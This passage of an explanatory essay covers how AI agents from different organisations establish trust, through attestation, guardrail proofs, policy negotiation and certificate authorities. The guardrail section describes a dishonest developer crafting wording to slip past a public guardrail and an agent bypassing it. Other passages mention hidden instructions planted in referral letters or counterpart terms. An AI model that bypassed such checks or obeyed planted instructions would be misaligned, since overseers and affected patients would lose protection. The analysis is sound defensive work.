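A more basic problem for the configuration view is that the registry checks the code hash only when it issues the card. The later exchange of nonces proves only that each side holds the right key. If the insurer changes the claims agent's code after receiving its card, as in the weekend swap, and its kernel keeps signing, the hospital will see a valid card with an outdated hash. Zou and colleagues let operators add trusted hardware, but the basic exchange doesn't include a fresh measurement. If it did, each kernel would return a signed report on the running code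 along with its answer to the challenge.

InterSAGE's challenge also needs work. In *RFC 9334*, the side doing the checking chooses the nonce, so it knows the answer is new. In InterSAGE, each side signs only a nonce that it generated itself, so the hospital can't tell from the signature alone whether the insurer's answer is new or a recording. The two sides then derive a shared secret by hashing the nonces and signatures. These have all crossed the network, so an eavesdropper could calculate the secret too unless another protocol encrypts the exchange. Having each side sign the other's nonce inside a mutual TLS connection would fix most of these problems.

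Zou and colleagues call InterSAGE a positioning paper, report no performance results, and leave formal proofs and attack tests to later work. The design is useful as a list of what a mutual check should cover, but it doesn't yet show that such a check would be secure or fast enough.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built and measured a narrower system, which proves that an agent is running a guardrail. A guardrail is software that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers. Users of a remote agent normally have to take the developer's word that a guardrail is running, and the developer may not want to reveal the agent's prompts to prove it.

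In their system, the developer places a public guardrail inside a wrapper program that controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE hashes the wrapper as it loads, before the developer adds the private agent, so the hash doesn't cover the agent. For each answer, the TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the question and answer. A user can check the first hash against the public code and the second against their question and the answer they received. The insurer could use this to prove that its coverage answers had gone through a public fact-checker while keeping the claims agent's instructions secret.

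The team tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but none of the trials involved an attacker trying to break the hardware or fool the guardrail.

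Running inside the TEE slowed the guardrail checks and the agent's answers by 25% to 38%. Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%, although a simple mean of their four measurements is about 30%. Signing the document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run the same agent. That is 18.5 times as much, mainly because the whole protected system has to fit in memory. The difference comes to less than $5 a day per server, which is small for a large organisation.

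The guardrails were a bigger weakness than the overhead. The content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. The fact-checker, Loki, caught 81% of false claims but failed to recognise 39% of true ones. A valid proof can therefore accompany an unsafe or false answer. A dishonest developer can make this more likely by studying the public guardrail to find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

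If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so the wrapper should accept only prompts and other material that can't be executed. The implementation's version for chat apps leaves the question out of the signed document, so an insurer using it could attach a genuine proof for "yes, the policy covers this" to a different patient's question.

### Private Cloud Compute

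In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a user's device won't send a request to a server that can't prove what software it is running. Apple introduced PCC in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The servers have to read a request to answer it, so end-to-end encryption can't hide the contents from them. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's own description of the design, explains how the device determines which servers may read its data.

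Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection. Each server attests to the release it is running, and the device compares the attested measurement with the log. The device then encrypts the request with the public keys of matching servers only, so a server running unlisted software can't decrypt it. Apple also publishes the software so researchers can examine the program behind a logged measurement. It allows itself up to 90 days to publish, so devices may meanwhile send data to a release that nobody outside the company has inspected.

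Only the device checks the other side's software. The server receives a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying the user or describing the device's software. That suits a service that tries to learn as little as possible about its users, but an insurer that wanted evidence about the software running the hospital's agent would need a second check.

Google announced its own version of PCC, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and its client devices also rely on remote attestation (MacRumors, *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2025). In 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA chips instead of Apple's own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and that the full set of protections will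 arrive gradually over a summer preview. Apple also continues to run its own servers (InfoQ, 2026).

PCC therefore shows that attestation can work in a major consumer service, including on another company's machines. It is weaker evidence that attestation can work between independent organizations. Apple writes the software for both the device and the server and decides which measurements are acceptable, whereas a hospital and an insurer would have to agree on the software and the acceptable measurements.

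### What a hash reveals about conduct

A hash identifies software without describing how it behaves. If the hospital receives the expected hash, it knows which program is running, but not whether the program interprets exclusions correctly. The hash would also stay the same if the claims agent followed a hidden instruction in a referral letter, because the letter arrives after the measurement.

Defenders of the view can reply that a hash links other evidence to a particular version of the software. If a laboratory has tested one version of the claims agent, the hospital can use an attestation report to confirm that the results apply to the version now answering. Jin and colleagues describe related work on "attestable audits", which prove that the model a user is communicating with has passed a security audit. This reply is sound, but the hospital learns only how the agent did on the test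 cases, and real referral letters may differ from them.

Attestation gives better evidence about behaviour that follows directly from ordinary code. PCC's servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after responding. Researchers can check these properties by reading the program, and attestation then shows that the servers are running the same program. The hospital could similarly get good evidence that the insurer's system deletes a diagnosis after use, but not equally good evidence that a language model will give correct answers about knee operations.

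### Models that run somewhere else

Many agents don't contain a model. They send text to a model hosted by another company and act on the reply. Throughout Jin and colleagues' experiments, the agent used GPT-5.1 and the wrapper used Llama Guard 3, both through outside services. The signed documents covered the code that called these models but not the models themselves. If the supplier had replaced Llama Guard 3 with a weaker content filter under the same name, the hash would have stayed the same.

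The wrapper can reduce the uncertainty by accepting only a particular certificate from the model's supplier. The user then knows which company received the text but still has to trust that company about the model, so this is an indirect form of the identity view.

A fuller solution is for the supplier to attest too. *RFC 9334* describes a composite device, such as a large router, in which one component collects evidence from the others and passes it to the verifier. The claims agent could do the same with its model host and tool servers. Apple's use of Google's data centres suggests that operators can protect large hosted models in this way. But the hospital would have evidence about the whole system only if every supplier attested, and one tool server without attestation could still leak the diagnosis or return false data.

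### Who decides which software is acceptable

A verifier can't interpret a hash without a reference value to compare it with. The insurer can publish its own reference values, but a match shows only that it is running the software it chose to run. To learn more, the hospital needs someone it trusts to inspect the software, which the insurer may regard as a trade secret.

Frequent updates add to the work. If an agent has five components, each with ten approved versions, a single hash of the whole agent could have 100,000 acceptable values. Measuring the components separately reduces the list to 50, but the verifier then needs rules about which versions work safely together. The proposed standard format for sharing such lists, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still a draft in early 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. According to the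 draft's summary, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to assess evidence itself.

So most hospitals would depend on a verifier, and the verifier would depend on manufacturers and software publishers. The security firm Trail of Bits raised this issue in *PCC* (2024), arguing that PCC's attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A company that controls both the keys and the list of approved software could in principle vouch for an untrustworthy server.

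A public log partly solves this problem because it makes a company commit to its list publicly. Independent attestation also helps. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, a certification authority, is providing attestation for Google's confidential computing that doesn't depend on Google's own verification. Both measures still require trusting someone, but a false report is harder to produce when several organisations would have to cooperate or fail at once.

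### Attacks on the hardware

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the key can forge evidence. The verifier would then receive a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected hash for software that the machine isn't running.

In October 2025, an academic team published an attack called TEE.fail. The team placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered Intel attestation keys by observing the encrypted traffic. With those keys, it could forge attestation reports for TDX, the Intel technology that isolates whole virtual machines. The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel doesn't claim that TDX stops physical attacks of this kind.

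An outside attacker would find it hard to get physical access to the machine that produces the proof, but a dishonest insurer may own that machine. Renting servers from a cloud company helps, because the insurer then controls the software but can't easily open the machine. The hospital then has to trust the cloud company, as Jin and colleagues trusted Amazon.

Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might get hold of a server. It photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. It also hides the user's identity from the systems that route requests, so an attacker who breaks into one server can't direct a particular person's data to it. For PCC in Google's data centres, Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak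 user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so an attacker would need more than one vendor's stolen key to pass this check.

A large insurer that rents cloud servers can probably use these defences if its cloud provider offers them. A small clinic that runs its scheduling agent on a back-office computer has no such provider, so under a strict version of the configuration view, the insurer would have to reject the clinic's agent.

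## The view that both sides should agree on rules before any data moves

Two honest organisations can have conflicting duties. Suppose the hospital has promised its patients that outside companies will delete their records within 30 days, while the insurer has a legal duty to keep the evidence behind each coverage decision for 90 days. Both agents hold valid credentials and run the software their owners tested. Once the diagnosis reaches the insurer, one of the organisations will have to break a rule. Checking certificates and software hashes would not have revealed the conflict, because they don't contain either organisation's rules.

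Supporters of this view therefore want the two sides to compare their governance constraints and agree on common terms before exchanging any data. The timing matters because some duties begin when data is received. The hospital can protect the patient's privacy by not sending a diagnosis, but once the insurer has received it, the law may forbid the insurer to delete it, and investigators could then identify the breach but not repair it.

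Companies already settle such questions in data-sharing contracts, which lawyers may take weeks to negotiate. Two agents that meet for the first time and need an answer within hours can't wait that long. The law does allow for agents to reach agreements themselves. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* cites the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which provides for contracts between electronic agents even when no individual has reviewed the terms. A 2024 United Nations model law applies the same principle across borders. If agents can bind their owners this way, the owners have good reason to want the terms checked first.

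### Computing the common terms

A channel can open only if both sides permit at least one of the same interactions ($C_A \cap C_B \neq \varnothing$). Suppose the hospital and the insurer each state four rules for a session in which the hospital sends coverage questions with diagnoses attached.

| Term | Hospital's rule | Insurer's rule | Common terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the insurer keeps a diagnosis | At most 30 days | At least 14 days | 14 to 30 days |
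| Where it stores the diagnosis | EU only | EU or US | EU |
| Onward delegation to other agents | None | At most one hop | None |
| Requests in the session | At most 50 | At most 200 | At most 50 |

Let $r$ be the retention period in days, $\ell$ the location, $d$ the number of delegation hops and $q$ the number of requests. Then

$$C_A = \{(r,\ell,d,q) : r \le 30,\ \ell = \text{EU},\ d = 0,\ q \le 50\}$$

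$$C_B = \{(r,\ell,d,q) : r \ge 14,\ \ell \in \{\text{EU},\text{US}\},\ d \le 1,\ q \le 200\}$$

$$C_A \cap C_B = \{(r,\ell,d,q) : 14 \le r \le 30,\ \ell = \text{EU},\ d = 0,\ q \le 50\}$$

For a numeric term, the software takes the higher of the two minimums and the lower of the two maximums. For a list, it keeps the items that appear on both sides. If any resulting minimum is above its maximum, or any resulting list is empty, the two domains have no common terms.

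In this case the two sides' acceptable terms overlap, but they still have to choose a retention period, because any whole number of days from 14 to 30 satisfies both. The hospital would probably prefer 14 days and the insurer might prefer 30. A simple tie-break is to take the shortest period that both permit. The agreed terms would then be 14 days' retention in the EU, no onward delegation and up to 50 requests.

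If the insurer raised its minimum to 90 days, the retention period would have to satisfy $r \le 30$ and $r \ge 90$, which is impossible. The other three terms would still match, but the hospital's agent would have to refuse contact, because every interaction that meets the insurer's terms would break the hospital's retention rule. A compromise of 60 days would break both rules.

A person might still resolve the conflict. The insurer's duty may cover only the evidence that it made a decision, in which case it could delete the diagnosis after 30 days and keep the decision and a reference number for 90. With separate retention terms for the two kinds of data, the intersection would no longer be empty. But an agent should propose this only if someone at the insurer has established that a record without the diagnosis satisfies the law. The result of the comparison therefore depends on how much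 detail each side has included in its rules.

### Cui's negotiation between domains

In the last of Cui's three phases, the contacted domain proposes the terms of a trust agreement. Cui sets out another five-step procedure for cases where the two domains' policies conflict.

1. Policy disclosure. The domains share the relevant fragments of their policies. The hospital might send its retention and location rules and leave out its rules on staffing.
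2. Conflict detection. They identify where the fragments conflict, such as 30 days against 90.
3. Resolution proposal. One side proposes a change or an exception, such as separate retention periods for diagnoses and decisions.
4. Agreement finalisation. They agree on a merged policy that applies only to this collaboration.
5. Policy enforcement. Every participating domain enforces the merged policy.

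Sharing fragments protects confidential rules, but an undisclosed rule can cause a conflict after the domains have signed. Which side should disclose first is a separate problem.

The larger gap is in the second step, because Cui doesn't specify how the domains should detect a conflict. The draft makes an access decision a function of the home domain's policy, the foreign domain's policy, the task's policy and "dynamic context factors", but it doesn't define the function. In the 90-day case, one software company could follow the draft and refuse contact, while another could follow it and let the insurer's rule take precedence because the insurer holds the data. Cui also sets targets of under 30 seconds to establish trust between unknown domains and under 10 milliseconds to evaluate a policy, but nobody can judge whether these are realistic without knowing what the software has to compute.

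Organizations could make the problem easier by agreeing on baseline policies in advance, as emergency services do in one of Cui's scenarios. The services may have to work together after an earthquake, so their policies include looser rules that take effect when someone declares an emergency, and they review every action afterwards. A hospital could make similar agreements with the ten insurers that cover most of its patients. Lawyers would settle the difficult conflicts beforehand, and the agents would only confirm that each agreement still applies. This wouldn't help with an insurer the hospital has never dealt with. The looser rules also give each side a reason to declare emergencies, so the review afterwards has to have consequences.

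The February 2026 version of Cui's draft expired on 15 August 2026, and the IETF's record shows no publication stream for the draft. Cui sought to publish that version only as an informational document, which wouldn't have made it an internet standard.

### Contract negotiation in the Dataspace Protocol

Companies that share data have a more mature procedure. A dataspace is a federation of systems through which organisations publish data, negotiate agreements about its use and then give each other access. In the Dataspace Protocol, the party offering data is the provider and the party seeking it is the consumer. If the insurer needs clinical notes to decide on the knee operation, the hospital is the provider and the insurer is the consumer.

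The International Data Spaces Association's *Specification* defines a contract negotiation as a series of seven possible states.

| State | Who moves the negotiation there | What happens in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| REQUESTED | Consumer | The insurer requests the notes under a particular offer |
| OFFERED | Provider | The hospital offers them for 30 days' retention in the EU |
| ACCEPTED | Consumer | The insurer accepts the latest offer |
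| AGREED | Provider | The hospital accepts too and sends the complete agreement |
| VERIFIED | Consumer | The insurer confirms the agreement it received |
| FINALIZED | Provider | The hospital sends its own confirmation and makes the notes available |
| TERMINATED | Either | One side ends the negotiation |

The hospital can also open the negotiation by sending an offer. If the insurer dislikes the terms, it can reply with a request containing its own terms, and the hospital can answer with another offer. A negotiation changes state only when the receiving side acknowledges the message, so both sides should always have the same record of its state. If their records differ, they terminate the negotiation and start a new one with a new identifier. Either side can terminate at any stage without giving a reason.

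This sequence meets the main requirement of this view, that both sides agree on the rules before any data moves. Only the consumer can send the message that accepts an offer, and only the provider can send the one that finalises the agreement, so neither can complete the negotiation alone. The data becomes available only when the negotiation reaches the FINALIZED state. In the 90-day case, the insurer would turn down the hospital's offer, the hospital would turn down the insurer's request, and one of them would terminate the negotiation with the notes still at the hospital.

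The agreement records the time, the dataset, the terms and the two parties. The parties may have different identifiers from the software that negotiated for them, so the claims agent can negotiate an agreement that binds the insurer itself.

Each company has to write its own rules for deciding whether an offer is acceptable, because the protocol does not supply them. Dataloft's *Contract negotiation*, the documentation for one implementation, explains that the software calls a separate contract service at every change of state to decide whether to proceed. *EVES-005*, a specification from the German industry association ASCS, automates some of the steps, so that a consumer's software can accept an offer under preset criteria, and lets a user confirm the important ones. The protocol will carry out a careless "accept everything" rule just as it would a strict one.

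Both sides consent in this procedure, but the provider's credentials may go unchecked. According to Dataspace Builder's *Data sharing lifecycle*, the provider asks the consumer to prove its attributes, verifies the credentials and checks them against the contract's policies. The listed steps don't include a matching check of the provider, so the insurer could agree to the hospital's terms without learning whether the hospital was licensed.

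The Dataspace Protocol is much closer to a formal standard than Cui's draft is. The Eclipse Foundation's *Dataspace Protocol* (2025) is a stable release, and the foundation's working group now governs the specification, having taken over from the International Data Spaces Association. ISO/IEC (2025) registered it as a draft international standard in December 2025.

### Finding and proving the terms

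The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) addresses an earlier problem. An agent may have no reliable way to find the other side's terms or to prove later which version applied. The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger introduced LCP in June 2026, and its founding contributors included Google and IBM. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* quotes the association as saying that payment systems record what someone paid, identity systems record who acted, and LCP records the terms, the governing law and the means of recourse.

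Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a service puts a file at a fixed address on its website. The file needs only one field, the web address of a document containing the service's legal terms. Everything else is optional, including a fingerprint of the document, a requirement to accept the terms explicitly, and details of how the parties will settle disputes.

If the insurer adopted the fuller version, the hospital's agent would proceed as follows.

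1. It fetches the file from the insurer's website over an encrypted connection and downloads the terms.
2. It calculates a hash of the document and compares it with the fingerprint the insurer quoted.
3. It decides whether the hospital can accept the terms.
4. It signs an acceptance that contains the fingerprint, and the insurer returns a receipt.
5. Both sides keep the document, so either can later recalculate the hash and show which terms applied.

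In a purchase, the agent records the fingerprint with the payment. A coverage question involves no payment, so the hospital and the insurer would have to rely on the signed acceptance instead.

The fingerprint protects both sides from an unannounced change of terms. Agents may keep a copy of the insurer's file for up to 24 hours, during which the insurer might replace a 14-day retention period with a 90-day one. An agent that checks its copy against a newly quoted fingerprint will notice the difference. If the insurer publishes only the compulsory field, the agent has no fingerprint to check against.

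The third step matters most to the rules view, and LCP leaves it to the agent. The American Arbitration Association describes the protocol as an audit trail and "not a checkpoint in the transaction". It also advises companies to require legal context before a transaction closes, so a company can build its own checkpoint from what LCP supplies. LCP's *Level 4* lists "compliance gating" as a possible addition, but that level is advisory and prescribes no method of enforcement. The association runs arbitrations, so it benefits when companies name a forum for disputes in advance. Its point about missing records is still sound, because two companies can't resolve a dispute about retention if each has kept a different version of the terms.

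LCP also assumes that one side publishes terms and the other accepts them or goes elsewhere. People shop online this way, but the hospital has its own duties and can't simply adopt the insurer's terms. It could publish its own terms in a second file, since any organisation with a web server can use the format. The agents would then have to reconcile two documents, perhaps both PDFs of legal prose. According to the protocol's documentation, a signed acceptance is evidence of consent but doesn't by itself establish that the agent had authority to give it, which is left to legal doctrine (Legal Context Protocol).

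### Numbers, labels and linked rules

In all three designs, a program or a person has to decide whether two sets of rules are compatible. How well a program can do this depends on how the organisations write the rules. The sample capability profile in Cui's draft mixes two styles. It limits an agent to five concurrent tasks, which any program can compare with another limit. It also lists two compliance frameworks by name, "GDPR" (the EU's data protection law) and "HIPAA" (the main US health privacy law).

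Labels of this kind can match even when the rules behind them conflict. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, but sets no general limit in days. A hospital with a 30-day maximum and an insurer with a 90-day minimum could both truthfully declare compliance. A program that compared only the labels would open the channel that the numeric comparison blocked.

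The opposite mistake is also possible. A hospital in Portugal may protect records as strictly as HIPAA requires but omit the label because the US law doesn't apply to it, and an insurer that requires the label would needlessly reject it. Some of the sample profile's other entries are hard to compare. For example, it gives the data retention period as "ephemeral", and software can't check whether that meets a 14-day minimum unless someone has defined the word.

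Limits on time and location need definitions too. A thirty-day limit might start when the insurer receives a diagnosis or when it closes the claim, and it might or might not cover backup copies. "EU only" might restrict only the server's location, which would still let staff in Chicago read the file. The worked example also assumed that the insurer permits one delegation hop but does not require it. If the insurer sends every knee operation to an outside medical reviewer, it needs the hop that the hospital forbids, and the original terms have no intersection.

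Comparing one term at a time can also give the wrong answer when a rule links two terms. Suppose the hospital lets data be kept for up to 30 days in the EU but only 7 in the US, while the insurer still needs at least 14 days and can use either location. A term-by-term comparison gives 14 to 30 days for retention and "EU or US" for location. An agent might then choose 14 days in the US, which breaks the hospital's rule. The program has to compare complete combinations of terms. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations, although constraint-solving software can usually avoid examining each one.

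Computers can therefore compare rules reliably when both sides use the same terms with the same definitions, and the software keeps each term linked to its definition. This works for retention periods, locations, request limits and many spending limits, but not for duties such as taking "appropriate" security measures, because competent lawyers may disagree about what is appropriate.

### Conflicts in ODRL and XACML

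Standard policy languages deal with part of this. The Dataspace Protocol's agreements use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for stating permissions, prohibitions and duties. The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is an older standard for rules that a program applies to each access request. Both include ways to resolve conflicts.

Suppose one of the hospital's rules permits staff to send surgical notes to insurers, and another prohibits them from sending information about mental health. A note about the knee operation mentions that the patient takes medication for depression, so both rules apply. An XACML policy can let refusals override permissions, which keeps the note at the hospital, or let permissions override refusals, which allows staff to send it. It can also apply the first matching rule, so reordering the two rules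 changes the result. An ODRL policy can also give priority to permissions or to prohibitions. If its author specifies neither, a conflict makes the whole policy void.

These settings work well inside one organisation because an administrator can choose among them, but two organisations may have chosen differently. If the hospital's ODRL policy gives priority to prohibitions and the insurer's gives priority to permissions, the merged policy is void because it has two incompatible rules for resolving conflicts.

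The two sides can avoid much of this trouble by not merging their policies. One agent proposes a specific interaction, such as sending one diagnosis to be stored in the EU for 14 days, and each side uses its own software to test the proposal against its own policy. They go ahead only if both policies permit it. This gives the same answer as the intersection, and neither side has to interpret the other's policy language. They still need a common vocabulary for proposals. If the hospital's field is called "diagnosis" and the insurer's rules refer to "clinical finding", the insurer's software may fail to match the proposal to any of its rules.

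The drawback is that a refusal doesn't show the agents what would have been acceptable. They may have to try many proposals before finding an acceptable one, and each answer reveals a little about the other side's limits. A domain could reply with a counter-offer, as the Dataspace Protocol allows, but this would reveal more.

### Policies that a language model has translated

Most organisations keep their rules in prose, so somebody must first turn them into structured terms. South and colleagues suggest having a language model draft these terms for a person to approve, which would save a great deal of work. Companies already sell similar tools. Biometric Update reports that Sumsub, an identity-verification company, lets customers give a model their anti-money-laundering policy and get back a configured workflow within minutes. The report relies on the company's announcement and includes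 no error rate.

Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a similar task in *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025). They gave it written instructions and a guide to ODRL, and had it write usage policies for dataspaces. On a benchmark of 12 cases, the best configuration was about 92% accurate. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, which is old, but 12 cases are too few to show how often a model makes rare and serious mistakes.

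A score of 92% is also less reassuring when a decision depends on several rules. If a model had an independent 92% chance of translating each of the eight rules in the hospital and insurer example correctly, it would get all eight right with probability $0.92^8 \approx 0.51$. This is only an illustration, since the benchmark scored parts of a policy rather than whole rules, and real errors tend to cluster. But a single wrong word, turning "at most 30 days" into "at least 30 days", would reverse the hospital's main protection.

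Translating a policy into structured form is safest when an organisation does it once, in advance. The hospital can have a model draft its structured policy, pay a lawyer to correct it, and use it in thousands of sessions. It can't do this with the terms of an insurer its agent has just discovered. A model would have to interpret those terms unsupervised, and because they come from an unknown party, they might contain instructions meant to influence the model. A safer approach is for the hospital's agent to extract the terms it needs, ask the insurer to sign the structured version, and refuse contact if the insurer won't.

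### P3P and false declarations

The web industry has already tried comparing privacy rules automatically on a large scale. The W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) as a standard in 2002. A website described its data practices in a machine-readable policy, and the visitor's browser compared it with the visitor's preferences. Microsoft had adopted part of the system a year earlier in Internet Explorer 6. By default, the browser blocked certain cookies from third-party sites unless those sites sent an acceptable "compact policy", a string of short codes that summarised their data practices.

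Website operators therefore had a reason to send codes the browser would accept, whether or not the codes were true. Internet Explorer also ignored codes it didn't recognise, so a meaningless policy could pass. For some years Google sent one that began "This is not a P3P policy!", and the browser accepted its cookies.

*Token Attempt*, a 2010 study by Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, examined P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that had circulated online as a way around cookie blocking. Under Internet Explorer's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies left the site's cookies unblocked. The study checked for missing, invalid and contradictory codes. It couldn't detect sites that sent a well-formed policy and then ignored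 it, so the true share of misleading policies may have been higher. The W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

This is the best evidence against relying on declared rules, because it comes from a system that tens of thousands of websites used. If companies must declare a 30-day retention limit to get access to the hospital's data, some will declare it without changing how they store data.

Agents could avoid some of P3P's mistakes. Website visitors had no contract with the companies that set the site's cookies, but the hospital can demand a signed agreement and sue over a breach. LCP's fingerprints would help to prove what the insurer had promised. A verifier can also refuse a policy that it doesn't fully understand, which would have stopped P3P's meaningless codes. LCP is too similar to P3P here, because Legal Context Protocol advises software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise. That makes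 the format easy to extend, but if an insurer put an important restriction in a new field, the hospital's agent would ignore it.

Stricter parsing and signatures make a false declaration easier to reject or punish, but they don't guarantee that a declaration is true. Whether the insurer deletes the diagnosis depends on enforcement after the agreement.

### A trial in nuclear licensing

Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, applied a version of this view to nuclear reactor licensing. A company that wants to build a new type of reactor may have to answer thousands of questions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team designed the Regulatory Context Protocol (RCP), a set of extra rules for A2A, so that the applicant's agent and the regulator's agent could handle many of these questions directly.

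Before they discuss a reactor, the two agents exchange A2A Agent Cards, which are machine-readable descriptions of what each one does. Under RCP, a card must name the protocol version the agent supports, its role as applicant or regulator, and the cases it has authority to act on. If the declared versions are incompatible, the agents refuse to begin. Later messages must be one of a fixed set of types, and each carries a label such as "public" or "proprietary" that determines who may read it. A neutral host records every message, and an action with legal force can't go ahead until a named person signs it.

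The labels compared in the version check are much more useful than "GDPR compliant" because each version of RCP specifies exactly which message formats, permissions and procedures an agent must support. Two agents that declare the same version have therefore committed to the same detailed rules. But the check only compares declarations, so an agent could claim a version that it implements badly.

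The team tested the design on one hypothetical application, for software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked for the settings of a detection algorithm and then for evidence that the settings worked. The applicant's agent answered both questions, and the exchange took less than two minutes. Dave and colleagues estimate that a formal request usually takes 60 to 90 days. In another exchange, the applicant's answers revealed that no one had independently reviewed its test reports. The regulator's agent drafted a formal request for more information, and the process stopped for a human reviewer to approve the request.

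This shows that the parts can work together, including the pause for human approval. It is weak evidence about agreement between independent organisations, because the researchers built both agents on a common design and gave them the same permissions in the same case. Both exchanges were between agents with matching profiles, and neither tested whether agents from different suppliers would interpret the rules the same way or correctly refuse contact when the rules conflicted.

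The savings Dave and colleagues report come from a model, not from the trial. They calculate that a conventional review costs $89 million, based on 4,000 questions that take an average of 89 hours each at $250 an hour. They estimate that RCP would cut the cost by 50% to 77% and the time from 42 months to 15. The automation rates behind these figures are their own estimates. In their middle scenario, agents replace 95% of the human work on routine questions if the two sides share a protocol, and 80% if each side uses agents separately. They therefore assume part of the benefit they attribute to the protocol.

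Nuclear licensing also lacks the hardest part of the hospital's problem, which is agreeing on the rules. Federal regulations already specify what an applicant must submit and which information it may withhold, so the two agents don't need to negotiate. A hospital and an insurer in different countries have no such common rulebook, and someone would have to write one before their agents could simply compare version numbers.

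## The view that an outside authority should decide who may connect

Hospitals would struggle to find the staff to vet every insurer themselves. Suppose a country has 2,000 hospitals and 500 insurers. If every hospital vets every insurer and every insurer vets every hospital, that makes $2 \times 2{,}000 \times 500 = 2{,}000{,}000$ checks. If one authority vets each organisation once and the others rely on its answer, 2,500 checks are enough. With so many fewer checks to do, the authority can also do each one properly. It can send inspectors, demand accounts and make applicants buy insurance, none of which a hospital's scheduling agent can do in the seconds before it asks an insurer about a knee operation.

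Supporters of this view want a registry, certification authority (CA), network operator or state to admit both sides and expel offenders. The two parties can't expel anyone from the network on their own. An insurer that misuses one hospital's data may lose that hospital's business, but if an authority strikes the insurer off a shared register, it loses all 2,000 hospitals, including those that never heard about the incident. An authority can also write the common rules that a hospital and an insurer in different countries lack.

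Any such authority has to decide whom to admit, let others look up its members, revoke membership when something goes wrong, and settle who pays for losses. The organizations that run web certificates and European open banking have long experience with this work.

### Web certificates and DigiNotar

On the web, admission happens at two levels. Browser makers such as Google, Apple and Mozilla each keep a list of certificate authorities (CAs) they trust and require those CAs to pass regular audits. The CAs then admit websites, usually after an automated test that the applicant controls the domain name. Lookup happens when a browser follows a site's certificate back to a CA on the browser's list.

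Any CA on the list could issue a certificate for any name, so every website depended on the least careful CA, even if it had never dealt with that company. If there are $N$ CAs and each has an independent probability $p$ of a serious failure in a given year, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With 100 CAs and a 0.5% chance for each, that comes to about 39%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why careful vetting by most authorities isn't enough.

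DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, failed in this way in 2011. An intruder broke into its systems in June and issued a false certificate for Google's domains in July. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it didn't warn the browser makers. In August, somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, and the security company Fox-IT later traced its use to about 300,000 internet addresses. The fraud came to light when an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use, a protection other websites lacked.

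Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates, but DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody could be sure of revoking them all. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers. This meant browsers would also reject the certificates of its honest customers, including Dutch government services, and Microsoft delayed the change in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace theirs. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

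The main reform that followed was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets outsiders see what each CA has issued.

1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry within a fixed time, often 24 hours.
3. The CA puts these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that has too few of them. Chrome has required them for all new public certificates since 2018.
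5. Website owners, or monitoring services they hire, search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

The logs use a structure called a Merkle tree to make deletions detectable. Suppose a log holds four certificates with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$. It combines them in pairs until it reaches a single value, the root, which it signs:

$$r = H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. Anyone who has the certificate can then recalculate $r$ and compare it with the signed root. This proof needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes for a log of $n$ certificates, or about 30 for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An operator could show different roots to different people, so monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

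If DigiNotar's intruder had tried the same thing under these rules, Google could have found the false certificate within about a day, though some victims might have lost data before then. The logs also don't protect against an honestly issued certificate for a name that resembles the insurer's.

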